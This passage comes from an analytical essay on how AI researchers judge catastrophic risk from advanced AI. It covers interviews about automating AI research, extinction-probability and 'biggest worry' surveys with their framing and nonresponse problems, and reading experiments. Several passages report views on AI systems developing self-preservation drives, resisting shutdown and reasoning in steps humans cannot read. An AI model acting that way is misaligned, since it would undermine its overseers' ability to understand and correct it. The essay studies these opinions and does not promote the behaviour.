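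Merton's other explanation, absorption in a goal, fits the interviews better. An assistant professor working on machine learning said it was tempting not to stop and think about consequences because "I want to keep going" and get the results. A doctoral student prioritized technical and theoretical hurdles, and said consequences were never one of them. Participants blamed the pressure to publish, and one claimed that machine learning researchers could start a project and finish a paper within three months. None of the participants had used existing tools for thinking through a technology's effects, such as sets of prompt cards, and several wanted a checklist or examples of past mistakes.

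Many researchers assumed someone else was checking for problems. Doctoral students relied on their advisers to notice them, while several professors believed students had learned to deal with them in ethics courses. Others trusted the university boards that approve research on human subjects. But those boards protect study participants, and US rules bar them from judging a study's effects on society.

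Participants also thought their own work was too far from a finished product to do much harm, but none could explain at what stage research would need checking. If researchers apply the incremental view to responsibility and treat every project as just a step towards future work, they never reach a stage at which they have to ask where the work is going.

### Interviews about automated AI research

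For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers and asked about the future of their own jobs. They came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. Field sent 182 invitations and held the interviews in August and September 2025. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for non-profits.

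Field mainly asked participants how AI would speed up AI research, whether that speedup could reinforce itself, and how worried they were about it compared with other risks from AI. Field also asked whether their colleagues talked about the subject, which gives some evidence of what people discuss when no interviewer raises it.

Twenty of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make other dangers worse. "It just speeds up other threat models," one participant told Field. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would advance faster than institutions could understand it and respond. Six feared that whoever automated research first would gain a permanent lead. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set fixed thresholds that trigger a strong response,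 though almost all wanted companies to be more open about their progress.

Only two of the 25 interviewees clearly dismissed recursive improvement, the feedback loop in which AI systems design better successors. But 16 were sceptical at some point that the gains would build on one another and produce explosive growth. At least 11 must have both expressed this scepticism and ranked automated research among the most severe risks. Researchers can therefore doubt an intelligence explosion and still worry about AI, because even a doubling of research speed would halve the time regulators have.

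All the participants at frontier companies had seriously considered automated research and said that colleagues discussed it regularly. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the dangers themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Another said that even people at these companies who didn't believe in AGI joined these conversations. The claim that practitioners seldom ask what would happen if they succeeded was false of this group.

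Academics often said they had given the subject little thought. A doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers thought about it at all. Participants described professional reasons for avoiding it, including fear of losing funding or being taken for a crank. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where someone who doesn't criticise an idea seems not to know enough about it. AI's long history of unfulfilled promises had reinforced this scepticism.

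Embarrassment could stop researchers from becoming concerned, but it could also lead them to hide concern they already have. A professor who never mentions an intelligence explosion in a grant application may have decided that it is impossible, or may worry about it and want the grant. Academics' silence is therefore better evidence of what their departments reward than of what they believe.

### Small steps or a breakthrough

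Field's participants disagreed about how AI could come to do the work of AI researchers. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI systems matched human researchers. The others thought large obstacles remained. Researchers at frontier companies mostly expected incremental improvements to be enough, while academics more often thought a conceptual breakthrough was needed.

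Interviewees who expected progress to continue in small steps more often worked at companies whose staff regularly discussed the dangers of successfully building advanced AI. Several of those who saw less reason to worry denied that small steps would lead to advanced AI. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if incremental work led practitioners to underweight the risk.

One professor, who agreed with the company researchers on this point, described how automation might work. An AI system would search through the many choices that affect a model's performance, such as its settings and training method, and keep whatever worked. The leaf engineer's month of correcting labels and trying a larger network is a small example of such a search. If most AI research consists of small, testable changes, a machine that can propose and test them could do most of it. An engineer who sees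 the job as incremental then has a reason to expect AI to take it over, and research to speed up when it does.

The opposite view is that human-level AI will require major new ideas. McCarthy expressed an earlier version of it when he joked that human-level AI would need 1.7 Einsteins. A doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change how a field works. Even experienced scientists can't reliably tell in advance which ideas will do so, which leaves little to train a model on. Other participants thought that AI needed a breakthrough in memory, creativity or research taste. Someone who thinks this way may spend every day raising a benchmark score by half a point and remain calm because they think that no number of these small gains will add up to such a breakthrough.

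Seeing AI progress as incremental can therefore raise or lower a person's concern, depending on what they expect the small steps to add up to. If a survey's only question were whether AI progress is gradual, the worried company researcher and the calm engineer would give the same answer.

Many participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and usually expected the ideas to be harder for AI. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes a similar distinction. He concludes from public papers and products that everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development already exists. He is more tentative about creativity, and writes that people should prepare for models to supply original research ideas if scaling trends continue. Epoch AI's later test of original research supports the participants who thought that ideas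 were the obstacle.

AI's ability to carry out research has improved faster than at least one participant expected. This researcher, at a frontier company, assumed that the length of task AI could complete would double every four months and that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away, which implied AI would reach them in spring 2027. By November 2026, the best models could already complete tasks on METR's tests that take a person about a working week.

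Another researcher at a frontier company found a gradual path reassuring. In this researcher's view, the automation of AI research was already under way, and people would be able to see it happening as a growing supply of labour rather than a sudden breakthrough. The researcher suggested three milestones to watch for. First, people would no longer be able to understand how a model works. Then the model would stop reasoning in steps that they can read. Finally, it would achieve things that it could not explain to them.

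The reassurance depends on who can see these changes. Field reports that 20 participants clearly addressed what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Only four expected a full public release, and half expected companies to keep their most capable models internal. Employees of such a company might see capabilities rise week by week, while a regulator who saw only the released models might see no change for a year and then a large jump. Seeing the changes would also warn people how much they no longer understood, but it would not necessarily give them a way to respond.

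### Why companies and universities differ

Participants offered Field several explanations for the divide. One was that people who expect rapid progress leave universities for companies that pay enormous salaries and have huge research budgets. Another, from one participant, was that people inside the companies remember what models were like two and four years ago, and have seen the arguments made then for why progress would stop proved wrong.

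Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by interviewing the same people before and after they change jobs. If experience matters, sceptics who join a frontier company should become more concerned. Field interviewed each person only once. The four people who had left frontier companies held mixed views, but four is too few to support a conclusion.

The divide also fits poorly with MacKenzie's certainty trough, which predicts that a technology's builders will have more doubts than its committed users. Field's company researchers were the group most confident about the path to automated research. They were much less confident that people could manage what followed, so the theory may explain doubts about control better than doubts about capability.

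Some participants thought attitudes also varied by country. A professor in China reported that people on the social network Weibo considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared about profitable applications. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom and contrasted it with Silicon Valley. These are second-hand impressions from a few people. But if the professor is right, working for an AI company is not enough to make someone expect an intelligence explosion, and the culture of a few companies matters more.

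The figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalised to the whole profession. Only about one invitation in seven led to an interview, and people who find the subject interesting were probably more likely to accept. A programme that trains AI safety researchers paid for the study, which may have put some sceptics off. Field also ended each interview by asking for the names of others who held different views or had thought deeply about the subject, a method called snowball recruitment. This helped Field find dissenters, but it favours people who are known for having an opinion.

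Field alone devised the categories and sorted the interviews into them, with help from an AI model for some of the figures. Nobody else sorted them independently, so it is unknown how often a second reader would have disagreed about, say, whether someone saw a "clear path". The contrast between companies and universities rests on seven people in one group and nine in the other. Those groups are small, but the contrast is more believable because people in both described it themselves.

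The remaining explanation for the divide is hype. A startup founder whom Field interviewed pointed out that AI companies have to keep raising billions of dollars. Field's interviews were anonymous, so participants had little to gain by exaggerating, but people can sincerely believe claims they profit from. This financial motive better explains why people believe AI will be powerful than why they fear losing control of it, although calling AI dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

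In July 2026 more than 1,200 frontier-company employees expressed similar concerns under their own names by signing a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A company trying only to impress investors would be unlikely to want its staff to ask for this. But a slowdown that applied to every company would not make any of them fall behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company helped shape the wording. Field notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both formally endorsed the statement. Signing it therefore required little courage from their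 employees, and the 1,200 signatures are weaker evidence of private concern than 1,200 anonymous interviews would be.

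## What large surveys of researchers measure

Gates and Field could follow up vague answers, but Gates spoke to only 97 people and Field to only 25. Surveys put fixed questions to thousands, and two of the largest seem to contradict each other, so people can cite whichever one supports their view of how worried practitioners are. In one, half of the researchers put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5 percent or more. In the other, only 3.4 percent named existential risk when asked what most worried them about AI.

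### The probability of extinction

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS and ICML, to take a survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress", according to the project's *FAQ* on its methods, and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants about $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 people who took part.

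Nearly every respondent twice gave a probability for something like extinction. In one question, they had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about AI causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

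| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, assuming machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for AI advances with no time limit, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4 percent for the version limited to 100 years. When respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, the mean for the worst one was 9 percent. This low figure is odd because respondents had to assume that the AI would be built, which should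 make a catastrophe more likely. Having to leave room for four other outcomes may have kept the figure down.

The answers about losing control are also odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. The gap is smaller than it looks, because most people answer in round numbers. If 51 percent of a group says 10 percent or more, the median is 10, but if only 47 percent does, the median can drop to 5. A four-point difference between random groups of this size could easily be chance. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, though, so naming a cause may make the outcome seem a little more likely.

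These framing effects, or changes in answers caused by a question's wording, are small compared with those on other questions. Some respondents were given probabilities and asked for a year for each, while others were given years and asked for a probability for each. The first group put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. In a 2023 study of college graduates, the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues found that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI fell nearly a millionfold when the question gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

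If AI researchers reacted in the same way, a 5 percent answer might mean little more than "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the chance is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave 10 percent or more, and they can't all have meant a tiny fraction. This is a persuasive reply to the concern about wording, but it doesn't show how much thought respondents gave to the number. Someone who has never estimated the chance of extinction may choose 5 percent because it sounds low without sounding dismissive.

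### The one thing that most worries researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, chose not to ask researchers for predictions. They thought that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* explains that the team valued the answers as evidence of what researchers currently see as risks.

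In June and July 2024 the team emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from the authors of AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left a blank box for the answer. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote something. The researchers read the answers, drew up 51 categories, and gave each answer up to three. Here are some of the results:

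| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety | 1.6% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |
| AI progress slowing down | 1.0% |

The 3.4 percent is about 126 people. Several other categories cover closely related worries. An example under "safety" was that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready in terms of safety", and one under "disempowerment" was that people will eventually lose their place as AI becomes more capable. The shares for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety, and disempowerment add up to 12.0 percent. The share of respondents who worried most about something in this group could be anywhere from 4 percent, if the answers overlapped as much as possible, to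 12 percent, if no answer fell into more than one of the five categories. The true share is probably in the upper part of that range, because the average answer had only about 1.4 categories.

At twelve percent, the group would rank above malicious use, but that doesn't show that losing control of AI is researchers' main worry. Some of the answers have little to do with extinction. One person in the "advanced AI" category wrote only that "the most interesting one is AGI", and an answer about alignment could concern a bank's loan software. Other categories can be merged too. O'Donovan and colleagues found that nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. With 51 categories, the ranking depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. On any reasonable grouping, though, most respondents named something other than losing control of advanced AI.

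### How both results can be true

A researcher can think AI has a 5 percent chance of causing extinction and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist and which they think will almost certainly get worse. If a survey records only each researcher's biggest worry, it will miss this researcher's concern about extinction.

Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern within their own survey. They showed 1,345 respondents 11 scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came first, with 86 percent calling it a substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh. Similar respondents gave extinction a median probability of 5 percent, so most of the apparent conflict between the surveys probably comes from differences in the questions rather than in the respondents.

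Most researchers in these surveys were also optimistic on balance. In O'Donovan's survey, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweigh its risks or are about equal to them. In Grace's, 68 percent thought good outcomes from machines that can do every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48 percent of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

A researcher who believes the 5 percent estimate but gives it little thought while focusing on other priorities may be underweighting the risk in practice, even if the estimate is correct. Others may report the number without really believing it, or may take the question about worries to be about problems they encounter at work. Grace and colleagues have published their anonymised data, so anyone could check how respondents who gave extinction a high probability rated the 11 scenarios.

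Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. Similarly, the computer scientists Do and colleagues interviewed agreed that consequences were important but put off thinking about them. The survey answers could also reflect a reasonable judgement that the problem will be easier to study once advanced systems exist.

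Of 671 respondents, 55 percent said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Some may have been thinking of the fear that robots will come to hate people, which is not part of Russell's argument. Still, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that most researchers are alarmed.

### Belief in AGI

O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents whether they agreed that AGI is inevitable. Fifty-one percent agreed, 24 percent disagreed and the rest did neither. The team did not define AGI or mention a date, so some people who agreed may not expect it for 300 years.

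Among people who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. Hype was the main worry of 2 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. This gives some support to the incremental explanation, because researchers who don't expect the field to reach AGI rarely worry most about what would happen if it did, and some worry more about hype.

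In the whole sample, about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible and 29 percent were in favour. People who thought AGI inevitable were more likely to favour speed, and Tech Brew (2025) reports that they were also more likely to see more benefits than risks overall. This suggests that expecting AGI is not enough to make people cautious.

Someone who expects AGI to cure diseases has a good reason to want it soon, and someone who thinks it is inevitable may see little point in delay. People can also easily agree that AGI is coming without having thought about what it would do. Any test of the hypothesis should therefore separate expecting AGI from considering its consequences. The survey measured only the expectation, and about 95 percent of the people who expected AGI named some other worry.

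The split also makes it harder to accept O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from the free-text answers, that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as potential superintelligence. If they did, it would be strange for a majority to think AGI inevitable, unless many of them meant something fairly modest by AGI. The free-text answers show that researchers worry mostly about how people use AI, which doesn't establish what they think AI will become.

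### Objections to asking about extinction

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Some required respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were carefully analyzing the risk, and thought the survey should have focused on specific risks and policies to reduce them.

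Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, argued that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts adds that people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about this risk, which the public could find very reassuring if it were true. Even rough guesses are enough to show that the claim is false.

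Dietterich's objection about assumptions applies to the question with five outcomes. The three questions about extinction and disempowerment did not require respondents to assume that such machines would exist, and the answers were as high or higher, so the assumption does not seem to have produced the 5 percent figure. His broader complaint is harder to answer, because simply asking about extinction may suggest that it is a serious possibility. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents had to consider everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, but the survey still asked every respondent about extinction.

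Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how extinction would happen. Specifying a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates, since the question that named loss of control had the highest median. But the lack of one does make the numbers harder to interpret. AI Impacts acknowledges that it does not know which disasters respondents had in mind, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability. Some respondents might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship that uses AI to control everyone, which could count as an existential catastrophe even if no AI escaped human control.

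Others have objected to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and Open Philanthropy has ties to effective altruism, a movement that considers AI a major threat to humanity. AI Impacts replies that much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias, and that this kind of work is easy to fund without trying to please anyone. It has also used almost identical questions since 2016, so it could not easily adjust them to get a convenient result in 2023. The funding could still have influenced its original choice of questions.

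### People who did not answer

Fifteen percent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. On the general question about AI advances, 47 percent of respondents put the risk at 10 percent or more, which amounts to about 7 percent of everyone contacted. Because the other 85 percent didn't respond, the share of everyone contacted who hold this view could in principle be anywhere from 7 to 92 percent. Narrowing that range requires evidence about the people who didn't take part.

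The AI Impacts survey has more evidence than most on whether its respondents were representative. Ninety-five percent of them finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Only 10 percent said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, and people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent. Women were less likely to take part and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction, so their underrepresentation probably lowered the overall estimate.

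Some people did decline to take part because of their opinions, as Dietterich did. AI Impacts guesses, from an informal poll with only 12 respondents, that they may be about 10 percent of those who did not respond. If all of them would have put the risk at zero, and the other nonrespondents resemble the people who answered, the extra zeros would make up 8.5 percent of everyone invited. The new median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, where the answer is still 5 percent. It would therefore be hard for a modest number of missing sceptics to change the median.

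Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also received an invitation but did not respond, because she generally ignores requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the survey attracted more junior people, who get less email. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at those conferences might have ranked the risks differently.

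O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3 percent of the people they invited finished it, compared with 14 percent for Grace's survey. After the team removed some responses, the final sample was 4.3 percent of those invited. The survey offered no payment, and the team does not report comparing respondents with non-respondents. AI Impacts, which is defending its own survey, makes several of these criticisms, and it is right that a larger sample is not necessarily more representative. The low response rate would matter most if people with an unusual main worry were more or less likely to reply, which is unknown.

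An audience at Harvard illustrates how strong self-selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a public event about existential risk from AI, attendees answered a version of Grace's general question about extinction and disempowerment. Their average was 50.5 percent, about three times that of the AI researchers. Self-selection was not the only cause of the difference, because the wording was slightly different, the audience was not made up of AI researchers, and more than two years had passed. The 2023 sample shows no sign of self-selection that strong. Bias could also lower the estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

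Both surveys sampled published authors, so they missed engineers who ship software but don't publish papers. Of O'Donovan's respondents, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations. Grace and colleagues had enough industry respondents to analyse separately, and that group's median was also at least 5 percent. But "industry" includes bank fraud teams as well as frontier AI companies, so the result is weak evidence of what the people who train the most capable models think.

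### Surveys with other questions

O'Donovan and colleagues summarise three more surveys. In one, conducted before the models of 2026 appeared, the AAAI asked 475 respondents about the direction of their field. 76 percent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. Many researchers who are calm about advanced AI therefore have a reason for their calm, which is that they don't expect current methods to produce AGI.

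This finding is compatible with the majority who told O'Donovan's team that AGI is inevitable. A researcher can believe, as McCarthy did, that AGI will arrive eventually but needs new ideas. Researchers who believe this can easily postpone thinking about success, because the necessary ideas do not exist yet and their daily work does not obviously bring those ideas closer.

Luye Bao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8 percent, and grouped them by their patterns of answers. The largest group, at 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 percent of the public. A further 21 percent of the scientists were simply positive, and almost none were indifferent. The Pew Research Center (2025) found that 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about the technology than the American public, but that both groups wanted more regulation.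 If these samples are typical, few AI scientists lack an opinion about the effects of AI, though their opinions may be about jobs, privacy or medicine rather than advanced AI.

A 2022 survey of computational linguists came closer to existential risk but asked for agreement instead of a probability. Thirty-six percent agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 5 percent could choose either answer, depending on how they interpret "plausibly." Only 327 people responded, about 5 percent of the survey's target population.

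### How far opinion has moved

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' forecast for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, but their concern did not rise sharply. The average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who put it at 10 percent or more fell from 48 to 38 percent. The fall may not be real, because the 2022 sample was much smaller and more than a quarter of its respondents did not finish. The median was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and a different team that asked machine learning researchers the same question in 2019 found a median of 2 percent. Russell once suggested that researchers ignored the question of what would happen if AI succeeded because success seemed too far away. If so, their concern should have risen as forecasts shortened.

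The share of researchers who said that society should give AI safety research a higher priority did rise, from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Researchers also considered Russell's problem more important than they had in 2016.

The AI Impacts series has since continued with *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which reports its 2024 results. Even those answers are now about two years old.

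A July 2026 study by MIT and the University of Queensland is more recent but covered much smaller disasters. According to International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause catastrophic harm within five years, and put it at 10 percent or more for 18 of them. AI with dangerous capabilities ranked first at 21.5 percent, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21 percent and the concentration of power at 18 percent. The article's headline misreports the 21.5 percent estimate as "one in five" scientists thinking that AI could develop dangerous capabilities, which confuses a probability with a share of respondents.

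The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The study's 21.5 percent and the earlier 5 percent for extinction therefore measure different things, and an expert could hold both views at once. The 272 participants were also experts on AI in a broad sense, and may not build or study machine learning systems for a living.

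The surveys give better evidence that researchers' views have shifted on the pace of development. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, including 5 percent who chose "much slower", while 27 percent chose the current speed and 39 percent chose faster progress. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems.

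That looks like a rise of at least 15 points in three years, but the two figures are not directly comparable, and any of several differences between the surveys could account for it. The 2023 question was about AI as a whole and did not offer stopping as an option, while the later one was about the most capable systems. Some people who want better medical software might still favor slowing those systems down. Sandle's figure also comes from a news report that leaves unclear who sponsored the survey, how researchers were selected and exactly what they were asked.

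*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of frontier AI companies, suggests the same, but it has no response rate because the list of signatures does not show how many colleagues saw it and declined to sign. Researchers can also come to favour a slowdown without thinking extinction any more likely. Between 2016 and 2023, support for giving safety research a higher priority rose by 21 points, while the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 percent.

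## Whether thinking or reading about the risk changes opinion

If practitioners underestimate the risk because they never ask what success would bring, those who have thought about it should be more worried than those who haven't, and getting the others to think about it should raise their estimates. Surveys show a modest link between having thought about the risk and worrying about it. Experiments provide weaker evidence that the thinking causes the worry, partly because they were small or studied people who don't build AI.

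### Familiar terms and sceptical answers

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of work in machine learning. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Seventy-seven percent said that technical AI researchers should be concerned about such risks, so at least a fifth of respondents thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

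Field also asked how well respondents knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of different goals to call for the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of the term, about 16 percent knew a little about it, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term, but this conflicts with the paper's own table because it leaves out those who knew a little about it and those among the 63 percent who had heard of it.

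People who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risk overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. With 111 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.40 to −0.05. Some other differences were larger. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. But Field compared several terms with several beliefs, so a few of the links could be due to chance.

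Knowing a term is also only a rough measure of whether someone has considered the idea. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. At least 14 percent must have agreed with this while knowing little or nothing about the term.

The answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought we could switch them off, considered the risks overstated and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected it to try to preserve itself, thought researchers should be concerned and knew more of the safety terms. The clusters are loose, because Field linked any two beliefs whose correlation reached 0.25, and when correlations are that weak, many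 people can hold an unusual combination of beliefs.

Practitioners who extrapolate from the systems they work on would naturally hold the tool view, since a leaf classifier has no goals and stops when the engineer stops it. Field's results partly support this idea. On a five-point scale of agreement, industry staff averaged 3.50 on the claim that future AI will be a tool without goals, against 3.09 for academics. However, they agreed slightly less than academics that we can always turn AI off, or that AGI is too far away to worry about. Only 16 percent of respondents worked in industry, so a few different answers could reverse any of these gaps.

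### How much thought people had given the subject

AI Impacts measured thought more directly, by asking respondents how much they had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". Each of the five possible answers came with an example. "Very little" meant that respondents could not remember thinking about the subject, and "a little" meant that it had come up in conversation a few times. "A lot" meant that they had thought enough to have their own views, and "a great deal" meant that they had a particular interest in it.

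Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave a median probability of 9 percent on the questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, while those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little" gave 5 percent. On the separate question about the long-run outcome of machines that can do every task, both groups gave a median probability of 5 percent to an extremely bad outcome. If neglect were the main reason for low estimates, people who had thought little about the subject should have given much lower estimates than everyone else.

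One table in the paper, which seems to show a much stronger link, can't be right. It lists 71 percent of the people who had thought a lot as giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of those who had thought little. But a group in which 71 percent of people answer above 10 cannot have a median of 5. The table also conflicts with the figure of 38 percent for the whole sample, which would require almost nobody who had given the subject "a moderate amount" of thought to be that pessimistic.

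The most likely explanation is that someone swapped two entries. In the same table, 41 percent of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely good outcome more than a 10 percent chance. If 41 percent belongs to the bad outcome and 71 percent to the good one, the figures agree with both the medians and the overall 38 percent. The gap in pessimism would then shrink from 37 points to seven, and people who had thought more would also be slightly more likely to expect an extremely good outcome.

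### What could produce the link

Even if people who think more about AI risk do worry more about it, the link has several possible causes. Thinking about the risk may increase worry, as when an engineer reads Good's paper and raises their estimate of the risk from 1 percent to 5 percent. But an engineer who is already alarmed by a demonstration may spend the next month reading about AI risk, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reverse causation could explain their result.

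A third factor may instead lead people both to think or read about the risk and to worry about it. A person who enjoys long abstract arguments will probably read more about advanced AI and also find the arguments more persuasive. A doctoral student whose housemates belong to the effective altruism movement may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry from them. In either case, giving the same reading list to an unworried colleague might not change their opinion. The link supports the incremental explanation only if thinking about the risk itself causes worry.

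The choice of people to survey can also create a correlation, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose a survey reaches 100 ordinary researchers, of whom 30 know the term "instrumental convergence". Half of those 30 call the risk overstated, and so do half of the other 70, so the correlation is zero. Now add ten safety researchers, all of whom know the term and none of whom call the risk overstated. Of the 40 people who now know the term, 15 (37.5 percent) call the risk overstated, compared with 50 percent of the rest. The correlation is now −0.12, about half the size of Field's.

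Field's sample resembles this example. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of it, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics. Recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show how much of it remains. But leaving them out could hide a real effect, because some people go into safety research because an argument convinced them.

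### Experiments with readings

Random assignment can separate these causes. If a computer picks at random who reads which text, the readers' existing worries and tastes can't determine what they read.

Field's survey included an experiment of this kind. Each respondent rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again. The texts were:

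- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which summarises the danger of badly specified objectives
- an excerpt from Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", a vivid account of AI progress in the near future
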